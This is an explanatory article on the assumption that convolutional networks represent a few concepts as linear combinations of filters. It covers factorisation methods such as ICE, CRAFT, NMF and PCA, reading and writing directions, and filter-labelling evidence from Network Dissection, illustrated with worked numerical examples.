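# The assumption that convolutional networks represent a few concepts as linear combinations of filters

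## What the assumption says

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images. During training it learns many small pattern detectors, and it classifies a new image by applying them layer by layer. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford course lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, when transformers, a different architecture, began to replace them.

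A network that recognises zebras may well have something inside it that corresponds to "stripes", but nobody put it there by hand and nothing marks where it is. Researchers use "concept" to mean a property like this, which a person could name and use to label an image or part of one. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods for connecting concepts to a network's internal numbers. Some of them need labelled examples of each concept. Others work without labels by collecting the internal numbers for many images in one large table and approximating it by the product of two smaller ones. Researchers hope that the rows of one of the smaller tables will turn out to be concepts. This hope rests on an assumption about how convolutional networks represent concepts.

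### Filters, channels and activation vectors

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a smaller block of learned weights, for instance 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The result measures how strongly the patch matches the filter's pattern. A filter five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 in 28 places, so sliding it over the whole image produces a 28 × 28 grid of responses, which is called the filter's channel.

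A layer has many filters. If it has six, it outputs a stack of six channels, called its activation map. Li and colleagues draw this output both as six grids and as a single 28 × 28 grid with a list of six numbers at every point. The second drawing matters here. The list at each position is the activation vector, which holds everything the layer passes on about one patch of the image.

Filters in the next layer extend through all six channels, so they respond to patterns of earlier responses. First-layer filters often detect oriented edges and opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters. Between layers, most of these networks apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Every entry of the resulting activation vector is therefore zero or positive.

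An edge detector in a convolutional network may be a direction in the space of channels rather than a single channel. The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, from Dive into Deep Learning, warns against treating each channel as the detector for one thing, because training optimises the channels to be useful jointly.

### The assumption and its formula

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, turn that caution into an explicit premise. They used matrix factorisation to find a network's concepts and study how deliberately misleading images disturb them. The method's main assumption, they write, is that convolutional networks learn "few relevant concepts", each of which can be represented by "a linear combination of convolutional filters". They add that information about a concept is therefore distributed across channels.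 They cite two works for this statement. *Net2Vec* by Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained detectors for named concepts on top of a network's filters. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced a factorisation method called ICE.

The formula is short. Run a set of images through the network up to a chosen layer and write all the activation vectors underneath one another. This gives a matrix A with one row per image position and one column per channel. Then look for two matrices W and M that minimise

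‖A − WM‖

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm: square every entry of the difference, add the squares, take the root. M has k rows, called components, each with one entry per channel. W has one row per image position and k columns, and its entries are the amounts of each component at that position. Every activation vector thus becomes, approximately, a weighted sum of the same k components.

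The number k is small. In ResNet50, a widely used network, the layer that Mikriukov and colleagues chose has 2,048 channels. Fifty images with 7 × 7 positions each would give 2,450 activation vectors, so A would hold about five million numbers. With ten components, W and M together would hold about 45,000, less than one per cent of that. If W and M can still closely reconstruct A, the activation vectors vary in far fewer ways than 2,048 channels would allow.

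The formula does not depend on how the image is arranged, so shuffling the rows of A would not affect the result, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) points out. It also leaves open which W and M to choose, and methods differ in the constraints they add. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from A and returns the directions of greatest variance, all at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of W and M to be zero or positive, so components can add up but never cancel. NMF suits activations taken after a ReLU, since A then has no negative entries either. ICE writes the same equation as V = SP + U, where U is the leftover error. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) calls a linear relation between concepts and activations a popular assumption in concept-based interpretability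 generally.

### An example with three channels

Suppose a layer has only three channels, and the network represents two concepts in it. An eye adds (2, 1, 0) to the activation vector and fur adds (0, 1, 3). At a position with one part eye and two parts fur, the activation vector is

1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6).

The vector (2, 3, 6) is a row of A, the two concept vectors are the rows of M, and (1, 2) is the matching row of W. The three values together show whether the patch contains an eye, fur or both, but the middle channel's value of 3 alone does not, because that channel is part of both concepts.

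All weighted sums of the two concept vectors lie in a plane in three-dimensional space. The vector (2, 3, 5) lies slightly off that plane, and the closest mixture of eye and fur is a distance of 2/7 from it. This distance is the reconstruction error. A real factorisation starts with only the activation vectors and has to find the plane, then the right two vectors within it.

### In what sense a combination of filters

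A component such as (2, 1, 0) lists channel values, and a channel value is a filter's response to a patch, which is a different thing from the filter. Before the ReLU the difference is harmless. Call the patch p and two filters f₁ and f₂. Twice the first response plus the second is

2(f₁ · p) + (f₂ · p) = (2f₁ + f₂) · p,

which is exactly the response of a single filter whose weights are twice those of f₁ plus those of f₂. Biases add in the same way. At this stage a weighted sum of channels really is a new filter.

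After the ReLU, the sum of two filters' responses no longer always equals the response of a single filter with the summed weights. Suppose two filters respond to a patch with 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, which add up to 1. A single filter with the summed weights would respond with 1 + (−1) = 0, and ReLU(0) = 0. Dive into Deep Learning similarly explains that a 1 × 1 convolution, which only computes weighted sums of the channels at each position, cannot simply be folded into its neighbouring layers because a nonlinearity usually follows each convolutional layer.

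Fong and Vedaldi use post-ReLU activations, and Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative activations because most recent networks have a ReLU. "Linear combination of filters" is therefore shorthand for a linear combination of rectified filter responses. In general, no single filter in the layer could replace this combination.

### Writing directions and reading directions

A second ambiguity, with larger consequences, is what a list of weights on channels represents. The list can be a writing direction, which describes what a concept's presence adds to the activation vector, or a reading direction, which is used to calculate from a given activation vector whether the concept is present.

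The distinction comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two sensors. The first records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the reading direction is (1, −1), which weights both sensors equally strongly. The writing direction is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only the first sensor. Someone who used the reading weights to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that it also reaches the second sensor. Haufe and colleagues point out that this kind of mistake could mislead a surgeon deciding where to cut.

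In another example, the two classes differ only in channel one, whose correlation with the class label is 0.83, compared with 0.04 for channel two. The best linear classifier still gives channel two twice the weight of channel one, because this cancels noise that the channels share. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, apply the distinction between writing and reading directions to vision networks, calling them encoding and decoding directions. They model an activation vector as a sum of writing directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, plus unrelated "distractor" directions and a constant. For one concept with writing direction s and one distractor d, a reading direction w must satisfy w · s = 1, so that it returns the concept's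 strength, and w · d = 0, so that the distractor doesn't affect the result.

If all writing directions had length one and were perpendicular, each could serve as its own reading direction. The eye and fur vectors are not perpendicular, since their dot product is 2×0 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 1. One reading direction that works for the eye is (½, 0, 0), which shows that a concept written on two channels can be read from one. It gives 1 for a pure eye, 0 for pure fur, and correctly gives 1 for the mixture (2, 3, 6).

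The eye's own vector measures the amount of eye less accurately. Its dot product with (2, 3, 6) is 7, and dividing by its squared length of 5 gives 1.4 parts eye when the correct amount is 1. For a patch of pure fur, the same calculation gives 0.2 parts eye instead of 0. Mikriukov and colleagues locate components in new images this way, by multiplying the new activation vectors with the components themselves (W′ = A′ · M). This is exact for PCA after subtracting the mean, because PCA components have length one and are at right angles to each other. NMF components generally overlap, so a map drawn this way can show a concept where it is absent. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the components fixed and rerunning the non-negative factorisation to find the amounts.

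The field uses the term "concept activation vector", or CAV, for both reading and writing directions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collect images with a concept and random images without it, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. Their CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is a reading direction. Zhang and colleagues call the components of NMF "non-negative concept activation vectors", but these are writing directions, because the method adds them up to rebuild A. Overlap is also common among classifier-based vectors. Kim and colleagues note that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular to each other.

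One can measure how far apart the two kinds of direction lie in a trained network. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) planted artificial concepts in images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could compare activations with and without the concept. They then estimated the concept's direction twice, once from the weights of a linear classifier and once from a regression of the activations on the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, the regression direction amounts to the mean activation of images with the concept minus the mean of those without it. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the regression came closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the images better.

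The two directions also have different practical uses. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, one can use the reading direction to find where a concept is in an image, and move an activation vector along the writing direction to see how the network's prediction responds to that concept.

This complicates the support for the assumption. The vectors in *Net2Vec* are weights for detecting a concept, so they are reading directions, while the components in ICE are writing directions. A detector may need many filters even if the network does not spread the concept over many filters, because some of the weights may only cancel something else, as the second sensor does in the heartbeat example.

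### Four claims in one

The assumption bundles together four claims, and any of them could fail while others hold.

The first claim is that concepts are spread over channels. In the example, the eye's vector has two non-zero entries, and the middle channel is used for both concepts. Others hold that each concept has its own filter, so that every writing direction has a single non-zero entry and one could interpret a network by labelling its filters one at a time. This view is also linear, since a single filter is a linear combination in which all other entries are zero.

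Linearity means that more of a concept moves the activation vector further in the same direction, and that two concepts together produce the sum of the vectors each produces alone. The opposing view is that a concept occupies a region or a curved set in the space of activation vectors, which no single direction can describe.

The word "few" is the loosest part of the statement. Zhang and colleagues fitted each factorisation to images of a single class, so a small k there means few concepts *per class*, and the network as a whole could still represent a great many. Fong and Vedaldi start from the opposite premise, that a network may need far more concepts to interpret a complex scene than a layer usually has channels, which is why they expect concepts to share filters. One of the two works cited for the assumption is therefore hard to reconcile with part of it. The directly opposing view is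 that a layer represents very many concepts, possibly more than it has channels, along directions, with only a handful active at any one position.

Using the formula assumes the last claim, that factorisation can recover the concepts. Minimising ‖A − WM‖ selects only for a close reconstruction, and critics object that different sets of components can reconstruct A equally well. Haufe and colleagues say that factorisations in general are not unique without further assumptions, and that different assumptions generally lead to different results. In the three-channel example, the eye's vector could be replaced with (2, 2, 3), a blend of eye and fur, and (2, 3, 6) would still equal (2, 2, 3) + (0, 1, 3). The blend would not fit under NMF if the images included an eye without fur, because (2, 1, 0) would then require a negative amount of fur. If every eye in the images came with at least as much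 fur, the blend would fit perfectly.

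## The case for the assumption

A deep layer may have two thousand channels, and few of them mean much to a person who inspects them one by one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single channel holds too little information to be meaningful, so an explanation has to combine information from all the channels into a handful of vectors. They also wanted an explanation that one could check against the network. An earlier method called ACE cut images into segments, clustered the segments by their activations and treated the clusters as concepts, but it discarded some segments and offered no good way to get from the clusters back to a prediction. With a factorisation, one can multiply the two small matrices, feed the result to the rest of the network and compare the new prediction with the original one. Zhang and colleagues' method is called "invertible concept-based explanation" (ICE) because it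 allows this check.

### ICE, step by step

Suppose a network classifies photographs, and one of its classes is "dog". ICE first cuts the network in two at a chosen layer. The front part turns n images into activation maps, each with h × w positions and c channels. The back part, C, turns an activation map into a score for each class. Zhang and colleagues leave out the softmax, which most classifiers use at the end to convert scores into probabilities.

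Next, Zhang and colleagues stack the activation vectors of all n images into the matrix V, which has n × h × w rows and c columns. Because the images all come from the dog class, most rows describe part of a dog, such as an eye, mouth or ear. NMF then splits V into SP + U, where P holds the components, S holds their amounts and U is the leftover error. They tried between 5 and 50 components per class.

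A component is a long list of numbers, so ICE uses images to show people what it stands for. Each column of S, put back into the shape of the images, is a heatmap of one component. Averaging the heatmap over all positions gives an image's score for that component, and the images with the highest scores serve as its "prototypes". ICE rescales each heatmap to lie between 0 and 1 and highlights only the regions above 0.5. The viewer then names the component, and will probably call it "ear" after seeing five dogs with highlighted ears.

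The last step estimates the component's weight in the prediction. ICE moves an activation vector a slightly along the component p, forwards and backwards, and measures how the class score responds:

[C(a + εp) − C(a − εp)] / 2ε

for a very small ε. It averages this slope over positions and images. The explanation of a single photograph then lists how much of each component the image contains and how much each unit of it adds to the score for "dog".

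### What CRAFT changes

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps the factorisation but changes most of the procedure around it. To explain the class "dog", it collects the images that the network classifies as dogs, including misclassified ones. It then takes random crops of these images, resizes them and runs each one through the network. Averaging a crop's activation map over all positions gives one activation vector per crop, and these vectors become the rows of the matrix.

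One objection to ICE is that it finds localised concepts, treating grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. The factorisation ignores the order of the rows, so it would not cause this by itself. It could happen if the network's activation vectors for grass differ with position, and pooling would average some of that difference away.

For a new image with pooled activation vector g, CRAFT, like ICE, keeps the components M fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that minimise ‖g − uM‖². This is non-negative least squares, a convex problem, so any minimum the algorithm finds is the best one. Finding the exact optimum of the original factorisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. CRAFT therefore alternates between improving the amounts and improving the components until neither changes much, and the result can depend on the starting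 values.

CRAFT can also repeat the procedure at an earlier layer. Towards the end of a classifier, the activations of images from the same class become more alike, and one component may combine separate parts. If a component seems to mix concepts, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest, computes their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those. Fel and colleagues showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople a crop, and asked whether it fitted better with the original group or with the finer one. About three quarters of the answers in both groups favoured the finer one. Participants also had to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept. With the finer groups, laypeople's accuracy rose from 61 to 67 per cent, while the experts' rise from 70 to 75 per cent could be due to chance. If one component can turn out to be several concepts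 at an earlier layer, the number of components at the last layer is poor evidence that the network represents only a few concepts.

CRAFT also measures importance differently, because gradients become noisy far from the output. It multiplies the amount of each component by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector and records how the class score varies. A component's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when all the other components stay fixed. Since pooling discards positions, CRAFT locates a component by using gradients to trace its amount back to the pixels.

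The results can be persuasive. When a ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, Fel and colleagues recognised the two most influential components as dirt and as ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. They also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT's explanations were right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people without any. The explanations did not help with a classifier of two kinds of fox, where people were right 52 per cent of the time with them and 60 per cent without.

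### One problem, four constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve the same problem, known as dictionary learning. Each minimises ‖A − WM‖, where M is the dictionary. The methods differ in their constraints on W and M, and each constraint amounts to an assumption about concepts.

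ACE uses k-means clustering, in which each row of W contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The method replaces each activation vector with the centre of its cluster. This is appropriate if each patch shows exactly one concept and that concept is fully present. One advantage is that a cluster centre usually lies close to activations that the network produces.

By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other set of k components gives a smaller error than PCA's. Its drawbacks are that concepts have to be perpendicular and that an image can contain a negative amount of a concept, such as an ear. PCA also finds components based on variation, so it can miss a part that never varies. For example, if every picture of a dog shows the head, the head becomes part of the mean and not a component.

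With NMF, concepts are parts that add up and never cancel. They may overlap, and a patch may contain several.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to compute W from A, with at most K non-zero entries in each row of W. This assumes that only a few concepts occur in any one patch, although the dictionary may hold more components than the layer has channels.

Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, with reconstruction errors between those of PCA and k-means. They note that the combined dictionaries for different classes typically contain more components than the layer has channels. With ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ICE would need 10,000 components for a layer with 2,048 channels.

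The stated reason for combining W and M linearly is that it makes the concepts easier to understand. That is a good reason to prefer a linear explanation, but the way a network represents concepts need not be easy to understand.

### A small matrix factorised three ways

Suppose an eye still adds (2, 1, 0) to the activation vector but, to keep the arithmetic simple, fur now adds (0, 1, 2). We have four patches: one shows an eye, one shows fur, one shows both and one shows neither. The table gives their activation vectors and how each method rebuilds them with two components.

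| Patch | Activation vector | k-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1.5, 1) | mean + (1, 0, −1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Fur | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0.5, 1) | mean − (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 1.5, 1) | mean + (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) | mean − (1, 1, 1) | nothing |

With two clusters, k-means can group the patches equally well by whether they contain an eye or by whether they contain fur. Either grouping ignores the other part and leaves half of the variation unexplained. To reproduce the matrix exactly, k-means needs four clusters, one for each combination of eye and fur. With ten independent parts, it would need 1,024.

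PCA reproduces the matrix without error. The mean is (1, 1, 1), and the direction of greatest variance is also (1, 1, 1), which measures the total amount of eye and fur in the patch. The other direction, (1, 0, −1), contrasts eye with fur. (The table omits the scaling to length one.) Both components summarize the data accurately, but neither represents eye or fur alone.

NMF also reproduces the matrix exactly, and its two components are the eye and the fur. No other pair of non-negative components would work, apart from rescaled versions of these two. The non-negativity constraint also helps with new patches. For the activation vector (3, 1, 0), ordinary least squares gives about 1.42 parts eye and −0.08 parts fur, whereas non-negative least squares gives 1.4 parts eye and no fur.

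An SAE limited to one component per patch would need a third component, (2, 2, 2), for the patch with both parts. With a limit of two per patch, it could use the same components as NMF.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar example, with eyes and mouths, to explain why participants could match images to NMF's components more reliably than to PCA's. But NMF succeeds in this example because the parts add exactly, nothing is subtracted, and each part also occurs without the other. The example doesn't show whether a trained network meets these conditions.

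### What the architecture suggests

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, each activation vector describes a different patch through equivalent processing. This justifies stacking the vectors from all positions and images in one matrix, because each column always comes from the same filter. But sharing filters is no reason to expect the rows to be weighted sums of a few vectors. Someone who believed that concepts form curved surfaces could fit those surfaces to the same matrix.

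A more specific argument is that the ReLU makes channel values non-negative, which suggests describing them as sums of parts. Fel and colleagues add that non-negativity encourages many entries of W and M to be zero, so that each component uses few channels and each image few components. But a non-negative total can include subtractions. If a channel has the value 3 on dry fur and 1 on wet fur, wetness lowers it by 2, though no entry of the matrix is negative. NMF cannot represent wetness as a component added to fur, so it would need separate components for "wet fur" and "dry fur".

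The third argument is that the classifier at the end of the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can separate dogs from cats only if earlier layers put the activations for the two classes on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Each filter inside the network also begins with a weighted sum of the channels before it, which makes a concept that lies along one direction easy for the next layer to detect.

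These arguments support a weaker kind of linearity than factorisation needs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three meanings researchers have given the word. It can mean that a linear classifier can separate images with a concept from images without it, that the concept corresponds to a consistent direction, or that the vectors for simple concepts add up to the vector for their combination. The first does not guarantee the second, because a boundary can separate the two groups even if no fixed shift leads from one to the other. The final classifier requires only the first, and only for whole classes such as "dog", whereas ICE and CRAFT need the third for parts such as ears.

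### An exact identity at the last layer

The linear classifier does give ICE one solid advantage. In networks such as ResNet50, only two operations follow the last activation map. Global average pooling, or GAP, averages each channel over all positions, and a dense layer then forms a weighted sum of the averages. For one image with activation map A, the score for a class is

GAP(A)W + b.

Here W is the classifier's column of c weights, one for each channel, and b is a constant. This W is not the matrix of amounts in ‖A − WM‖.

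At every position, the activation vector is the sum of its row in SP and its row in U. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and P is the same at every position, so GAP(A) = GAP(S)P + GAP(U). GAP(S) lists the average amount of each component in the image, and GAP(U) lists the average leftover in each channel. Multiplying by W and adding b gives

GAP(A)W + b = GAP(S)PW + GAP(U)W + b.

The product PW contains each component's dot product with the classifier's weights. This number is the component's weight in the prediction, and it is the same for every image. The term GAP(U)W is the part of the score that the components don't account for, and ICE's fidelity curves measure how much such losses matter.

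For example, if the four patches in the table are the four positions of one image, the channel averages are (1, 1, 1). With class weights (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, the score is 1 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 2. With NMF's components, the average amounts are ½ eye and ½ fur, and PW gives weights of 2 and 4. The eye contributes 1 and the fur contributes 2, so the score is again 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

Fel and colleagues use this linearity to prove that, at the layer just before the classifier, four common ways of scoring a component's importance all give the best possible results on their three measures of faithfulness. One of the four is to remove a component and measure how far the classifier's score falls.

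At earlier layers, ReLUs and further convolutions come between the components and the score. Suppose a later filter computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is the amount of eye and y the amount of fur. A small increase in x has no effect while x + y is below 1, but raises the output by an equal amount once x + y is above 1. The eye's weight therefore varies between images, and ICE can give only an average. Networks that end in several dense layers with ReLUs between them, such as VGG16, have no convolutional layer at which the identity holds.

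The identity is exact, but it holds for any P, so it is not evidence that the components are concepts. With random components, U would grow to absorb the difference and the equation would still be true. One could also rebuild the four patches from fur and the blend (2, 2, 2), writing the eye as the blend minus fur. The average amounts would be ½ for the blend and 0 for fur, so the blend would contribute 3 and fur nothing. The score would stay the same, but the explanation would change. Requiring non-negative amounts would exclude this particular version.

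### Arguments from training and generalisation

Two mathematical results offer more direct support for linearity. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that hidden factors such as colour and position generate each image. They also assume that the factors form a vector of length one, that the vectors for images of the same class scatter around a central vector, that there are enough classes spread widely enough, and that no two factor vectors produce the same image. They prove that, under these assumptions, the activations of a classifier that minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, are a linear transformation of the hidden factors.

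If those conditions hold, every factor has a writing direction, given by one column of the transformation. This is a reason to expect linearity, but the proof covers only the activation vector that enters the final classifier, and it requires training to have reached the best possible loss. The transformation may mix the factors, so the theorem does not identify which directions belong to single factors. It also does not support the word "few" in the assumption, since it allows as many factors as the activation vector has entries.

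Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the observation that someone who has seen many cats sitting on people can recognise a person sitting on a cat. They ask what activations must look like for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to classify all combinations correctly. They also require that training on a different suitable selection of combinations leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, they prove that the activation vector must be a sum with one term per concept, and that different concepts must shift the vector in perpendicular directions.

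This is close to the additive form that ICE and CRAFT use, but stricter. The eye and fur vectors in the table add up perfectly but still fail the test because their dot product is 1. Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers can tell all combinations apart only if there are no more concepts than dimensions, which rules out an overcomplete dictionary of freely combinable concepts. Real models only partly meet the conditions. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, which learn from captions or unlabelled images, a sum of one vector per concept explained roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline.

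Much research assumes linearity without giving either argument. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the claim that networks represent features as directions, mostly in language models. It lists eleven papers that report supporting examples and more than thirty that use the claim to justify a method. It objects that a result about one feature at one layer is weak evidence about another feature at another layer, and that existing theory covers only the last layer. The second objection applies less to ICE than to most methods, because the ICE paper recommends using the last layer. CRAFT repeats its procedure at earlier layers, which the theory does not cover.

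### Restatements since 2025

Recent versions of the assumption keep the linear form but relax the claim that concepts are few. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe a set of concepts by all the vectors that come from adding them in non-negative amounts. For the eye and fur vectors, this "concept cone" is the flat wedge between them. It contains (2, 2, 2) but not (2, 0, −2), which is eye minus fur. They argue that unsupervised methods such as CRAFT and SAEs, and networks trained with labelled concepts, all learn such a cone and differ in how they choose it. PCA does not really fit this account, because its amounts can be negative.

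Researchers can test whether directions learned from labels lie inside a cone found without labels, but this test is weak by itself. On a ResNet50 with photographs of birds, the cone of an untrained, random SAE covered 65 per cent of the labelled directions by Rocchi and colleagues' measure, while that of a trained SAE covered 25 per cent. They attribute the high figure to the random cone's lack of learned structure, and recommend using coverage only together with other measures. The trained SAE did better on the other measures, such as predicting the labelled concepts' activations. Their standard dictionary has twice as many components as the activation vector has entries.

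*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the newer version as a formula, f(x) = Az(x). Each column of A is a direction, and z(x) gives the non-negative amount of each direction for an input x. At most K of these amounts are nonzero. The total number of concepts can be very large as long as each input involves only a few of them.

The older version is still in use. *FACE* (2025) looks for a "small set of interpretable basis vectors", and *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) follows CRAFT in using NMF and interpreting each component as one thing, such as a wheel or a stripe. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) instead fixes the amount of each component first, using a model that scores how well each part of an image matches a phrase, and then solves for the components that best rebuild the activations. Every component therefore has a name from the start, but the method must still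 assume that a weighted sum with one direction per name can describe what the network does.

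## Whether concepts are spread over many filters

Factorisation would be unnecessary if every concept had its own filter, and early findings made one filter per concept look plausible. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained to classify scenes, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to classify objects. (A "unit" is a channel in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a dense one.) The training did not require either network to have such a unit.

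### Labelling filters one by one

Bau and colleagues wanted a score that would work for any filter, so they merged several labelled image collections into a dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

For each filter, they record the responses at all positions in all images and choose a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. They then enlarge the channel to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. If M is the marked area and L is the area labelled with a concept, the score is

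IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas added up over the dataset before the division. This "intersection over union" is 1 when the two areas coincide and 0 when they don't touch. A filter that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept. If it passes for several concepts, only the best one becomes its label. The number of different labels in a layer is its number of "unique detectors".

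The threshold is low. If the marked and labelled areas are equally large, only about 8 per cent of each needs to overlap. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the study in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* and found filters for buses and aeroplanes that scored above 0.25, well over the minimum.

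People mostly agreed with the labels in deep layers. Raters looked at the patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and judged whether a label described most of them. At conv5, the last of its five convolutional layers, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human-written ones. At conv1, the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable, 194 of the 256 at conv5.

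### Rotating the axes

Even if all these labels are correct, single filters may not be special. A deep layer may contain so much information that almost any weighted sum of its channels would match some concept in Broden.

Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied each activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix Q, so that every new channel was a weighted sum of the old ones. This loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the original vector. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. If random directions were as interpretable as the original channels, the number should have stayed about the same.

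Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. In both, single channels matched concepts less well after rotation. They also retrained the dense layers of the scene network on its rotated features. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining on unrotated features. How well single channels match concepts is therefore weak evidence of how well a network can classify.

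The axes are probably special because functions such as ReLU act on each channel separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared the axes that an activation function favours with the ordinary channel axes and with random ones, and activations lined up only with the favoured axes.

Comparisons between separately trained networks give less consistent results. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that networks trained from different random starting weights matched each other better channel by channel than after a rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that, except in the narrowest networks, the units of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones. It also reports that, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, retraining could not undo a random rotation and accuracy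 fell significantly. The difference may be because a dense layer can absorb a rotation of its inputs by changing its weights, whereas applying a ReLU to rotated values gives different results. Both papers are evidence against treating the channel axes as arbitrary, but they disagree about whether training leads different networks to the same axes.

### Why random directions can look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had earlier reached a conclusion opposite to that of the rotation test in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked at what the images that most activated a unit had in common. Then they did the same for a random direction v, using the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with v.

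In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those that most strongly activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also picked out images that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them.

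But they judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest activations. Suppose dogs give channel one values up to 10, wheels give channel two values up to 10, and no image contains both. In the direction (0.8, 0.6), the strongest dog scores 8 and the strongest wheel scores 6. Every image above 6 shows a dog, so the direction looks like a dog detector, but wheels also appear if the cut-off is lowered to 5.

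In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that the top images for one random combination of filters consistently showed heads, but the combination matched heads less well when scored by IoU over the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their own analysis does not explain what the network does with the remaining images. The rotation test is better evidence because it scores directions over a whole dataset, although the score uses only the top 0.5 per cent of responses.

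### How much single filters miss

The images that activate a single filter most can also make it seem to detect a concept better than it does. Under an earlier definition, a unit is an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activate it most show the same thing. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so a unit could meet this definition while responding to fewer than 5 per cent of the images in its class.

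Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured hit rates and false-alarm rates for individual units. The hit rate is the share of a class's images that push a unit above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do so. Even the most selective units in AlexNet had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. The same was true of units that earlier work had described as object detectors in two other networks. They conclude that convolutional classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

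That conclusion is about whole objects. A filter that responded perfectly to wheels would be a poor detector of bicycles, since it would also respond to cars. But Fong and Vedaldi found similar gaps when they scored filters pixel by pixel on each image. For "dog" and "train", the best single filter had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no response in the image passed the threshold. Bau and colleagues' score sums areas over all images, so it can hide such failures.

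### Counting channels and concepts

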